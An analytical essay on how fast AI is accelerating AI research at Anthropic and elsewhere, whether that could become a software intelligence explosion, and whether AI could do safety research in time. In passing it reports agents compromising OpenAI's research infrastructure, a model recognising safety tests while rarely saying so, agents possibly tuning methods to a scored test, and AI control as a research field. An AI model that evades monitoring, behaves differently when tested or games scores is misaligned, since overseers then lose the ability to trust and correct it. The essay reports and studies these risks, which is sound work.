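If AI were making research much faster, Anthropic's models should be improving faster than they used to. In the April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said the effect of AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall progress. It wrote that AI was mainly speeding up engineering and helping less with research judgment. This is compatible with the March poll. By Greenblatt's rule, a fourfold uplift speeds up research by a factor of 2.1, which speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8,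 less than a doubling. The exact figure depends on how much of AI progress comes from algorithms.

Anthropic's public position then shifted in August, when it reported that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a confidential version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since told prospective investors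 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

The strongest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

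The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the new rate at 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates of this ratio from other ways of analyzing the data range from 1.1 to 2.9.

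The unreleased models make it hard to argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump, after which progress returned to its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that one could argue this from the public models alone. Including the unreleased models also raises the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier system card.

A jump combined with a smaller acceleration remains possible. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well. dprkay also noticed that two of the unnamed internal models have the same dates as public ones, and took them to be different versions of the same underlying models. If so, the graph has fewer independent observations than points.

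The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are compared. It fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. If Anthropic trailed its rivals in 2025, part of its later gain was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth for the frontier. But if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, those models' scores overstated their ability, and 1.4 is too low.

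### Whether AI is the cause

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but believes that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. The speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI working on its own cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

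The industry has accelerated before without much help from coding agents. Epoch AI estimates that progress on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI later estimated progress at 14 points a year for the best reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

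The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist used this history to challenge METR's explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI, whose rate of progress roughly doubled and then stayed steady. Anthropic's rate did the same in late 2025. If AI-assisted research had caused the later acceleration, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up again, but each company seems to have sped up only once. Perhaps Anthropic learned to use reinforcement learning at scale a year after OpenAI did.

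This is a good objection, and METR's public evidence does not refute it. A better training method could make the line steeper for a long time, as it apparently did at OpenAI, so fast progress throughout 2026 does not show that AI is responsible. METR itself thinks other factors mattered in late 2025, which is consistent with the same explanation. Its reasons for thinking AI has since become the main cause may be sound, but Anthropic redacted them, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors.

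So outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment, which deserves weight because METR saw the private data and had not expected a large effect. Greenblatt, too, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. In the discussion of his April essay, he had put the researcher uplift from Opus 4.5 at about 1.3, which by his own rule gives a research speed-up of 1.15. People who change their minds after seeing evidence against their view are more persuasive than people who expected that evidence all along. But METR's range is wide, so the private data left a lot of room for interpretation.

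Benchmarks may also overstate how much progress in general ability has sped up. They favor tasks with clear answers, which suit reinforcement learning. Discussing its earlier findings, Epoch AI cautioned that progress may have sped up less on work whose results are harder to check. The index's scale is also arbitrary, so calling 29 points a year twice as fast as 15 assumes that a point near the top represents as much progress as a point lower down.

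### The best current estimate

METR's factor of 2 describes the overall pace of progress, so it has to be converted into a research speed-up, and only the part that AI caused counts. If AI raises the overall pace by a factor *P*, and algorithms normally supply a share *a* of progress, then:

research speed-up = 1 + (*P* − 1) / *a*

The AI Futures Project put the AI-driven part of METR's estimate at a factor of 1.7. That implies a research speed-up of about 2.1 times if algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, and 2.6 times if they account for 44%. The table applies the same formula to the other estimates of overall pace, attributing 80% of METR's measured accelerations to AI. For figures on researcher uplift, it uses Greenblatt's rule.

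| Evidence | Reported figure | Implied research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR survey | Uplift of about 2 | 1.5 |
| Kwa, from code output in spring 2026 | Uplift of about 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic poll, March 2026 | Uplift of about 4 | 2.1 |
| Informal reports from Anthropic staff, November 2026 | Uplift of about 12 | 3.9 |
| METR assessment, low figure | Overall pace 1.3 times | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| METR index with all developers | Overall pace 1.4 times | 1.5 to 1.7 |
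| METR assessment, central figure | Overall pace 2 times | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| METR assessment, high figure | Overall pace 3 times | 3.1 to 4.2 |

Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, gets a similar range of 2 to 3 for the speed-up in algorithmic progress but a much higher figure for researcher uplift. If researchers and computing power matter equally, that speed-up requires an uplift of 4 to 9, the squares of those numbers. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that it is now around 10, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less. Greenblatt's simpler rule ignores the loss of easy improvements and gives an uplift of 3.5 to 7 for the same speed-up.

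The most skeptical reading attributes much of the acceleration to one larger training run. On that view, the overall pace has increased by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, according to Globaia's summary of an analysis by three writers at the publication Scheme. That would still mean AI is speeding up research by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1.

A reasonable estimate is that AI is making research at Anthropic about 2 times faster as of October 2026, though anything from 1.3 to 4 times is plausible. This is slightly below what METR's central figure implies, because the public data cannot rule out a late benefit from reinforcement learning or a one-time jump. It is well above what Greenblatt expected in the spring. There is therefore about an even chance that AI has already doubled algorithmic progress at Anthropic.

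The estimate for the whole industry is lower and less certain, since no outside group has published a comparable investigation of another company. OpenAI's data shows heavy use and rapidly improving agents, but the company wrote in September that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of code, experiments and agent use. OpenAI now reports a capability index for its own models too, so an assessor with similar access could check it for the same change in pace. Finding a similar acceleration at OpenAI would answer much of nostalgebraist's objection, while finding a steady rate since 2024 would strengthen it.

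## Whether an early speed-up would grow or stall

If AI has made research at Anthropic about twice as fast, that research should produce models that are better at research, and the pace could keep rising. It could also level off at double the original speed, or fall back. The extreme case is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep accelerating AI progress by improving AI software, without more chips. For a modest speed-up to turn into an explosion, improvements must not get harder to find too quickly, research must be able to advance on a fixed supply of chips, training runs must get shorter, and AI must take over the parts of research it still does badly.

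### Returns to research

Improving AI software adds research labor but uses up the easier ideas. The usual test of which effect is stronger comes from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. The test uses *r*, the number of times software performance doubles when the total research input to date doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

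Suppose a fixed set of chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The ideas in the first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. Whether the speed-up then grows or stalls depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, rising 1.5-fold each time | Months taken | Papers needed, rising 3-fold each time | Months taken |
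|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Fourth | 8 | 6.75 | 0.8 | 54 | 6.75 |

If the number of papers rises 1.5-fold with each doubling, *r* is about 1.7. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and in theory infinitely many of them fit into eight months. If the number rises threefold, *r* is about 0.6 and each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before. No real software can improve forever, so *r* must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how much AI could improve before then.

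Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does all the work by comparing how fast software improves with how fast human research effort grows. Tadepalli uses a 2.5-fold yearly improvement in software efficiency and a 2.4-fold yearly rise in staff at the leading companies. The estimate of *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of staff, which is 1.07.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) reach a similar figure in more steps. They start from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes models more capable, and raise it to 4 for improvements in post-training. Then they cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of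 hardware. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to account for ideas getting harder to find by 2030.

| Basis of the estimate | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Forethought, allowing for fixed chips | None given | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |

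These ranges are too wide to show whether the true value is above or below 1. Davidson and Houlden's doubling for more capable models, for example, is a compromise between two kinds of evidence. One kind suggests a factor of 1.7, which would lower their final answer to almost exactly 1. Tadepalli's result also depends heavily on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho estimates with post-training included, the same division gives 2.7. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurs in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The share across all runs is 49%, but Tadepalli warns that this is not a probability, because it reflects the spread of published estimates.

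*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a different way to calculate whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do much of the work. It assumes that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, which makes *r* equal to 1. Progress would then sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the question is whether switching from 4.7 to 4.8 makes Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

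An early speed-up probably wouldn't grow. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.8. If AI gave no uplift at the start and the fourfold uplift in Anthropic's staff survey at the end, each point raised the uplift by about 9%. That overstates the gain in research speed, because faster researchers still have to share the chips. By Greenblatt's rule, a fourfold uplift makes research only 2.1 times as fast, or about 5% per point. However, these are averages over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

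### Chips for experiments

An idea for a better training method is worth little until somebody has tested it, and testing takes chips. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for chips to test their ideas.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labor can stand in for computing power. The table shows how much faster research would go if the supply of chips were fixed and labor and computing power started out equally important.

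| Researcher uplift | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 900 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 30 | 240 |

When σ is below 1, research speed has a ceiling, however much labor is added. The ceiling is 2 times the starting speed when σ is 0.5, and 4 times when σ is 0.67. But at an uplift of 4, the columns differ too little for any current measurement to tell them apart. The differences become large enough only at uplifts like 900, which Davidson and Houlden assume for full automation, with 30 AI copies replacing each researcher and each copy thinking 30 times as fast. A company's research could therefore speed up for a year or two and then hit a ceiling that the company had no way of detecting.

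The most direct attempt to estimate σ gave two opposite answers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing power became cheaper relative to salaries, these companies used far more of it per employee. At face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, meaning that labor and chips replace each other easily. But frontier models also grew, and an experiment close to frontier size became more expensive. When the study counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, it estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

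I would put little weight on either figure.

The study had no direct data on how companies divided their computing power, so it assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year, and final training runs 10%.

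Believers in an explosion have several replies to the chip shortage:

- Better software makes experiments cheaper. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size.
- Small experiments can predict large ones. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.
- Abundant AI labor could waste less. It could catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as the result is clear.
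- Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need few large experiments.

Davidson and Houlden add that growth in computing power has not let companies run more experiments near the size of their best models, because those models grew too. Software improved anyway, so being limited to a fixed number of such experiments may slow progress less than it seems. They also cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that having a tenth of the computing power would slow them by 40%. That implies a weight on computing power of about 0.22, half of Greenblatt's 0.45. But these were guesses about a tenfold change, and full automation would change the ratio of labor to computing power far more.

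The replies are weaker against a related objection. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that past estimates of *r* come from years of rapid growth in computing power, which may have caused some of the progress credited to research. If most good ideas help mainly at large scale, as the Transformer does, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon run out of ideas that worked on their hardware. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that companies found methods suited to larger scales because they were planning to scale up, and that with fixed chips they might have looked for and found different ones. Nobody has run the experiment that would decide between these explanations.

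### The length of a training run

Training a leading model takes about three months, according to Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025). If every improvement required training a new model, AI could go through only about four generations a year, however good its researchers were.

Companies can shorten training by accepting a smaller gain in capability. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency lets a company train its next model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. If each run is shorter than the last by a constant factor, even a long series of runs fits into a limited time. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Companies can also improve a model between major runs through post-training, which takes much less time.

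But in the example, shortening the training run uses up about a third of the software improvement, measured in orders of magnitude. If companies had to divide every software improvement this way, an *r* of 1.2 would fall to about 0.8, and progress would slow down. An *r* of 3 would stay well above 1. Training time is therefore a minor obstacle if returns to research are high, but it could prevent acceleration if they are as close to 1 as the central estimates suggest.

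### Tasks that stay with people

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, describes what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by:

1 / [(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*]

Human code review, already a bottleneck at Anthropic, can limit how much AI speeds up the work overall. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and two hours to review. If AI writes it eight times faster, the total falls from ten hours to three, a speed-up of 3.3 times. Even if AI wrote it instantly, the speed-up would be only 5 times, because review would still take two hours.

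AI could do the reviewing, but only if its judgment is good enough. *From AGI to ASI* says self-improvement could fizzle out if methods of evaluating AI's work don't scale up fast enough at the required quality. Choosing research directions also takes good judgment. In Anthropic's test, models usually did worse than researchers at moments when the researchers had chosen well.

Amdahl's law sets a permanent limit only if the human share of the work stays fixed. In Tadepalli's model that share can shrink, and if it falls fast enough, an explosion can happen without AI doing everything. Using METR's time horizons, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. By that estimate, automation is spreading about 3.5 times as fast as an explosion requires, although the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.2.

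That estimate is probably too optimistic. It assumes a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, so that only length makes a task hard. But a model that can complete a week-long software task may still be unable to review a risky change or pick the right experiment, even if those take an hour. The estimate also takes its mix of task lengths from 96 tasks in METR's test suite, and AI does much better on those than on typical work inside AI companies.

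The set of tasks that need humans could even grow. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress might then be very fast, but people would remain central to it.

Uneven automation could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. AI is especially good at improving what a computer can measure, such as how fully a program uses a chip. But a program that already uses half of the chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. If AI speeds up only this kind of work, progress surges until those gains run out, then slows to the pace of the work AI has not sped up. Someone watching the surge could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

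### Lambert's case against a takeoff

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has helped build open language models, thinks most important AI research is the kind that is hard for AI. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, written in response to *AI 2027*, Lambert describes research as messy work that relies on poking around in data, building intuitions and launching expensive training runs on a hunch ("yolo runs"). AI agents are good at repeated trial and error toward a narrow target. Lambert accepts that this makes models somewhat better, but doubts it would have led anyone to train GPT-3 or build o1.

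One of Lambert's examples comes from a model called Tülu 3. The team added a small set of artificial data meant to teach the model to follow instructions, and found that the data also improved its mathematics and reasoning. An agent optimizing a score for following instructions would have had no reason to look for those other gains.

Lambert also argues that if a little more computing power for research brought extremely rapid progress, companies would not use so much of their computing power to serve customers. He expected the share used for research to fall, and thought that growth in total computing power kept progress going.

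A reader who considers a software intelligence explosion likely defended *AI 2027* in the Interconnects comments, saying that the scenario does not assume that automating engineering is enough. In the scenario, fully automated engineering speeds up research about fivefold, though the reader thought threefold more likely. Getting from there to AI that can do all of the research would take people about five years without AI's help. The larger speed-ups come only after AI has also learned to do the messy parts of research.

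The reader gave two reasons to think AI could learn them. The field went from AlexNet, an early image-recognition system, to GPT-4 in about ten years. That was a bigger step, though growth in computing power drove much of it. Companies could also train research judgment directly, by rewarding a model when its ideas improve small training runs or when it correctly predicts an experiment's results. As for spending, if AI researchers made models much cheaper to run, the savings would soon cover the cost of their own computing power.

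Lambert said he rejected the fivefold speed-up from which the rest of the argument follows, and that faster research comes from computing power rather than ability. The reader was unsure what Lambert meant, and asked whether he thought even arbitrarily good researchers working a hundred times faster would make little difference.

Events since then have gone against part of Lambert's case. He predicted no obvious acceleration, but METR now estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share may have been tiny, but companies evidently do move computing power to AI systems that do research when they find those systems useful. Lambert's argument about judgment has held up better, since the work AI has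 taken over so far is mostly the kind he said it would be good at.

### The supply of chips

The models of a software intelligence explosion hold the number of chips fixed, but the real number keeps growing. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Because of this slowdown, part of any speed-up from AI may only replace growth that chips used to supply. If a company's computing power for experiments grew in line with chip sales, then by Greenblatt's rule that growth would multiply the pace of research by about 2.2 a year at the 2023 rate and by 1.5 at the current rate, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Researcher uplift would have to double every year to make up the difference. A leading company can avoid the slowdown for a while by buying a larger share of the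 world's chips.

AI could eventually speed up the supply of chips as well. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for AI improving software, 65% for AI designing better chips, and 80% for AI and robots building more chips. With all three together, the chance rises to about 90%. However, the loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest to start. A new chip design takes many months to reach production, and a new factory takes years. Local opposition can add to the delay. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

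### What a doubling needs and what a runaway needs

Most of the disputed premises matter for a runaway but not for a doubling.

| Premise | For research to go twice as fast | For progress to run away without more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | *r* can be below 1, but uplift must then keep rising to hold the pace | *r* must stay above 1 through many doublings |
| Labor in place of chips | Labor must replace some computing power at an uplift of about 3 to 10 | Labor must still replace computing power at uplifts in the hundreds |
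| Training time | Runs can take as long as they do now | Runs must keep getting shorter |
| Hard tasks | People can keep the judgment and much of the review | The human share must keep shrinking quickly |

A doubling is therefore weak evidence that a runaway will follow. It shows that AI is useful to researchers, which a runaway also requires, but provides little evidence about the premises in the last column. Further automation may not resolve the disagreement either. Toner and colleagues write that when AI automates another task, optimists expect it to help automate the next one, while skeptics conclude that only the harder tasks are left.

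The chance of a runaway through software alone is probably somewhat below one half, because two existing analyses make assumptions that favor one. Tadepalli's 49% estimate leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, and Davidson and Houlden assume a σ of 1, which rules out a hard ceiling.

But progress could be very fast without a runaway. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that, once AI does all the research, software improvements alone would fit more than three years of overall AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that they would fit in more than ten. The three-year result depends little on acceleration. With their median settings, full automation immediately makes software progress eight times as fast. They attribute half of all progress to software, so a year at that speed would bring four years of overall progress. The feedback adds little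 because each doubling at first takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and progress starts to slow a sixth of the way to the limits of software.

Even a speed-up that clearly fizzled could bring dramatic progress. If *r* is 0.7 and software takes a month to double for the first time after AI systems can do all of AI research, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software would still improve about 30-fold within that first year, which Forethought compares to the current yearly gain from chips, spending and software combined.

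## Whether AI could do the safety research in time

If AI makes capabilities research (the work of making AI systems more capable) several times faster, safety researchers will have fewer years to finish their work. But AI systems might also do much of the safety research. The leading companies are counting on this, and the danger of a fast crunch time would depend largely on whether they are right.

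### The companies' plan

The published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems a growing role in making later AI systems safe. In the version Ajeya Cotra described to 80,000 Hours in October 2025, once AI can do nearly all AI research, a company moves as much of its AI labor as it can from building stronger AI to protective work.

Alignment comes first, because the other work depends on AI systems that are honest and do what people ask. Each generation of AI would help control and align the next. AI could also improve security by finding and fixing flaws in power grids and weapons systems before attackers use similar AI to find them. Cotra adds defense against new diseases, and tools that help people reason well and reach compromises.

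Cotra says that many people worried about AI dismiss the idea of using it for safety research, because that means expecting the source of a problem to solve it. But societies have used a technology to deal with problems it created before. Cars made drive-by shootings possible, but the police got cars too. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because cars did not make every other technology advance faster, and people had far more than a year to adjust to them.

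The plan makes four main assumptions:

- There is enough time between AI becoming very useful for safety work and AI becoming uncontrollable, and people notice when this period begins.
- During that period AI is good at protective work as well as at making AI more capable.
- People can trust the results without having to check everything.
- Companies really do move the labor.

On the first, Cotra thinks the period needs to last at least six to twelve months even if nobody deliberately slows down. Cotra estimates it will last about 12 months, which leaves little margin. If AI went from some threshold of general ability to superintelligence within days or weeks, people would probably notice too late to redirect anything. The length of training runs makes such a sudden jump less likely but doesn't rule it out.

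The second assumption could fail if AI gains its abilities in an unlucky order. AI systems might become very good at one narrow kind of research, such as making models learn from fewer examples, and stay poor at everything else. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that such a narrow system could not take over anything. Cotra answered that it might stumble on a design for a far more general system. People would then have had months of warning, but no AI able to help them use the time. Wiblin suggested another bad order, in which AI can design dangerous viruses before any AI understands medicine and society well enough to work out countermeasures.

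Cotra expects AI to be less useful the further a job is from programming and machine-learning research. Much safety research is close to both, and some of the safety researchers Cotra knows already get large speed-ups from AI. Moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design are much further away. A company could use AI's research skills to make AI better at these jobs, but it would have to choose to put labor into that instead of its next model.

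### Whether companies would move the labor

Cotra thinks that if the plan fails, the most likely reason is that the companies never carry it out. At the time of the interview, none had said what fraction of its AI or human labor would go to safety once AI could do the research. Competition would be intense at that point. Cotra imagines a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers that puts only 100 of them on safety. That might still be more than it had on safety before, but it would be few given how fast everything else was moving.

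Moving some of the labor to safety might slow capabilities research less than this suggests. Suppose the company in Cotra's example moves part of its AI workforce to safety but keeps the same computing power for capabilities experiments. By Greenblatt's rule, moving a tenth of the workforce would slow capabilities research by about 6% and give safety 100 times as many workers as in Cotra's example. Moving half would slow it by about a third and give safety 500 times as many. The calculation leaves out the chips that safety experiments would need, and a company with rivals close behind may not accept even a 6% slowdown.

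Rules that bind everyone would remove the handicap, but they are hard to write. Wiblin suggested a contract in which every company spends half its computing power on safety, but Cotra thought it would run into antitrust law. If a government required the same share, officials would have to define safety research and send in auditors with enough technical knowledge to check whether the work qualifies. Cotra doubts that regulators have auditors like that now.

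In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused some training for two weeks. From then until early August, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments on its Astra-class models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. So the company can redirect resources when it has to. On August 7 it restricted Astra to more secure research environments. The number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concludes that computing power freed by new controls will naturally be put to other uses. It does not say how much of the other work concerned safety, but limiting one kind of research evidently does not lead a company to do more safety research by default.

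### Whether safety research would keep pace

Even with plenty of labor, safety research might speed up less than capabilities research. A simple model shows why the ratio matters. Suppose that at the old pace, *Y* years of capabilities research lie between AI that is useful for safety work and AI that is uncontrollable. If AI makes capabilities research *C* times faster and safety research *S* times faster, the period lasts *Y*/*C* years, and it contains:

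safety progress, in years at the old pace = *Y* × *S* / *C*

If *Y* is ten years and *C* is 10, the period lasts one year. Safety research still makes ten years' worth of progress if it also goes ten times faster, but only three years' worth if it goes three times faster. Nobody knows how many years of research the safety problems need, but a lower ratio leaves less room for error. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts doubt alignment research would match the acceleration elsewhere.

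One forecast estimates the order in which AI will make different areas of research ten times faster than they are today. The forecaster, who works on AI safety, picked five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research and scored each from 1 to 10 on seven factors. The two most heavily weighted factors are how clearly researchers can tell whether they have succeeded and how far progress depends on labor rather than computing power. The others are the length of the tasks, the balance between engineering and new insight, the amount of training data, the risk that AI deliberately does the work badly, and how much companies want to automate the area. Each score combines the forecaster's judgment with ratings from three chatbots. A higher total means AI should speed up the area sooner.

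| Research area | Purpose | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding: software that lets a model use tools and work in steps | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Producing and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Post-training methods | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 5.93 |
| AI control: getting useful work safely from AI that may be untrustworthy | Safety | 5.78 |
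| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | Safety | 5.53 |
| Better algorithms for pre-training | Capabilities | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisor | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

Four of the five capabilities areas rank above every safety area. The exception is pre-training, where testing a new idea takes so much computing power that extra labor helps less. Among the safety areas, control and tests for dangerous capabilities rank highest, since they involve a lot of engineering and companies have some interest in them. Alignment theory ranks last because it relies on insight and it is very hard to tell whether anyone is making progress.

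The averages are 6.45 for capabilities research and 5.21 for safety research. Clear feedback strongly favors capabilities research, and if safety research had equally clear feedback, the gap would shrink from 1.24 points to 0.06. Dependence on computing power favors safety research almost as strongly, since safety experiments tend to need fewer chips. If that factor counted for a little more than twice as much as the forecaster assumed, safety research would have the higher average. Someone who agrees with Nathan Lambert that progress comes mainly from computing power should therefore be less worried about safety research falling behind.

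The forecaster spent about a week on this and is quite uncertain about both the scores and the weights. The scores also give only an order, not dates. A gap of one point might mean a few weeks, and a single advance in AI could speed up every area at nearly the same time. But a long gap would be serious. In the forecaster's example, capabilities research reaches ten times today's speed in 2030 and alignment research does so only in 2032. Those two years would bring twenty years of capabilities progress at today's pace.

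Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that the same asymmetry exists. Capabilities researchers have tests that an AI system can practice on and cannot easily cheat. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, the best score rose from around 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Safety properties such as honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to define, let alone score.

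Capable models can also often recognize safety tests and may behave better during them than elsewhere. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which measurements of the model's internal activity indicated that it had recognized a test in 29% of transcripts. The model's text mentioned this in only about 1%. A high score on an alignment test is therefore weaker evidence than a high score on a programming test, which checks whether the code works.

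Some safety research has no metric for success. For example, alignment researchers have to decide what it means for a system to be aligned, and how it should behave when two people with authority over it want different things. An AI system could write thousands of pages on these questions without anyone knowing whether it had made progress.

### What automated safety researchers have done

Anthropic has tested how far AI can get on a safety problem that does have a score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes agents that worked on a small version of a central difficulty in alignment, which is that people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. In the experiment, a weak model took the place of the people. It labeled training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model had to learn from those labels without copying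 the mistakes.

The score is the share of a performance gap that a training method recovers:

gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and a student trained on correct labels gets 80%, a student that reaches 70% using the teacher's labels has recovered half of the gap.

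The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. The agents came up with their own ideas, ran the experiments, and shared findings and code with one another. They worked for 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, according to Anthropic.

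The comparison somewhat favors the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents had about seven times as many hours. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time, so part of the 97% may come from tuning methods to that particular test. People still chose the problem and designed the scoring, as Anthropic acknowledges. They also gave each agent a different direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made slower progress.

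The results carried over unevenly to other settings. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. One of the agents' better methods had recovered 78% of the gap in the original setting. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it raised the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they drew out the larger model's own judgments poorly, and they had tried only one way of doing so. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

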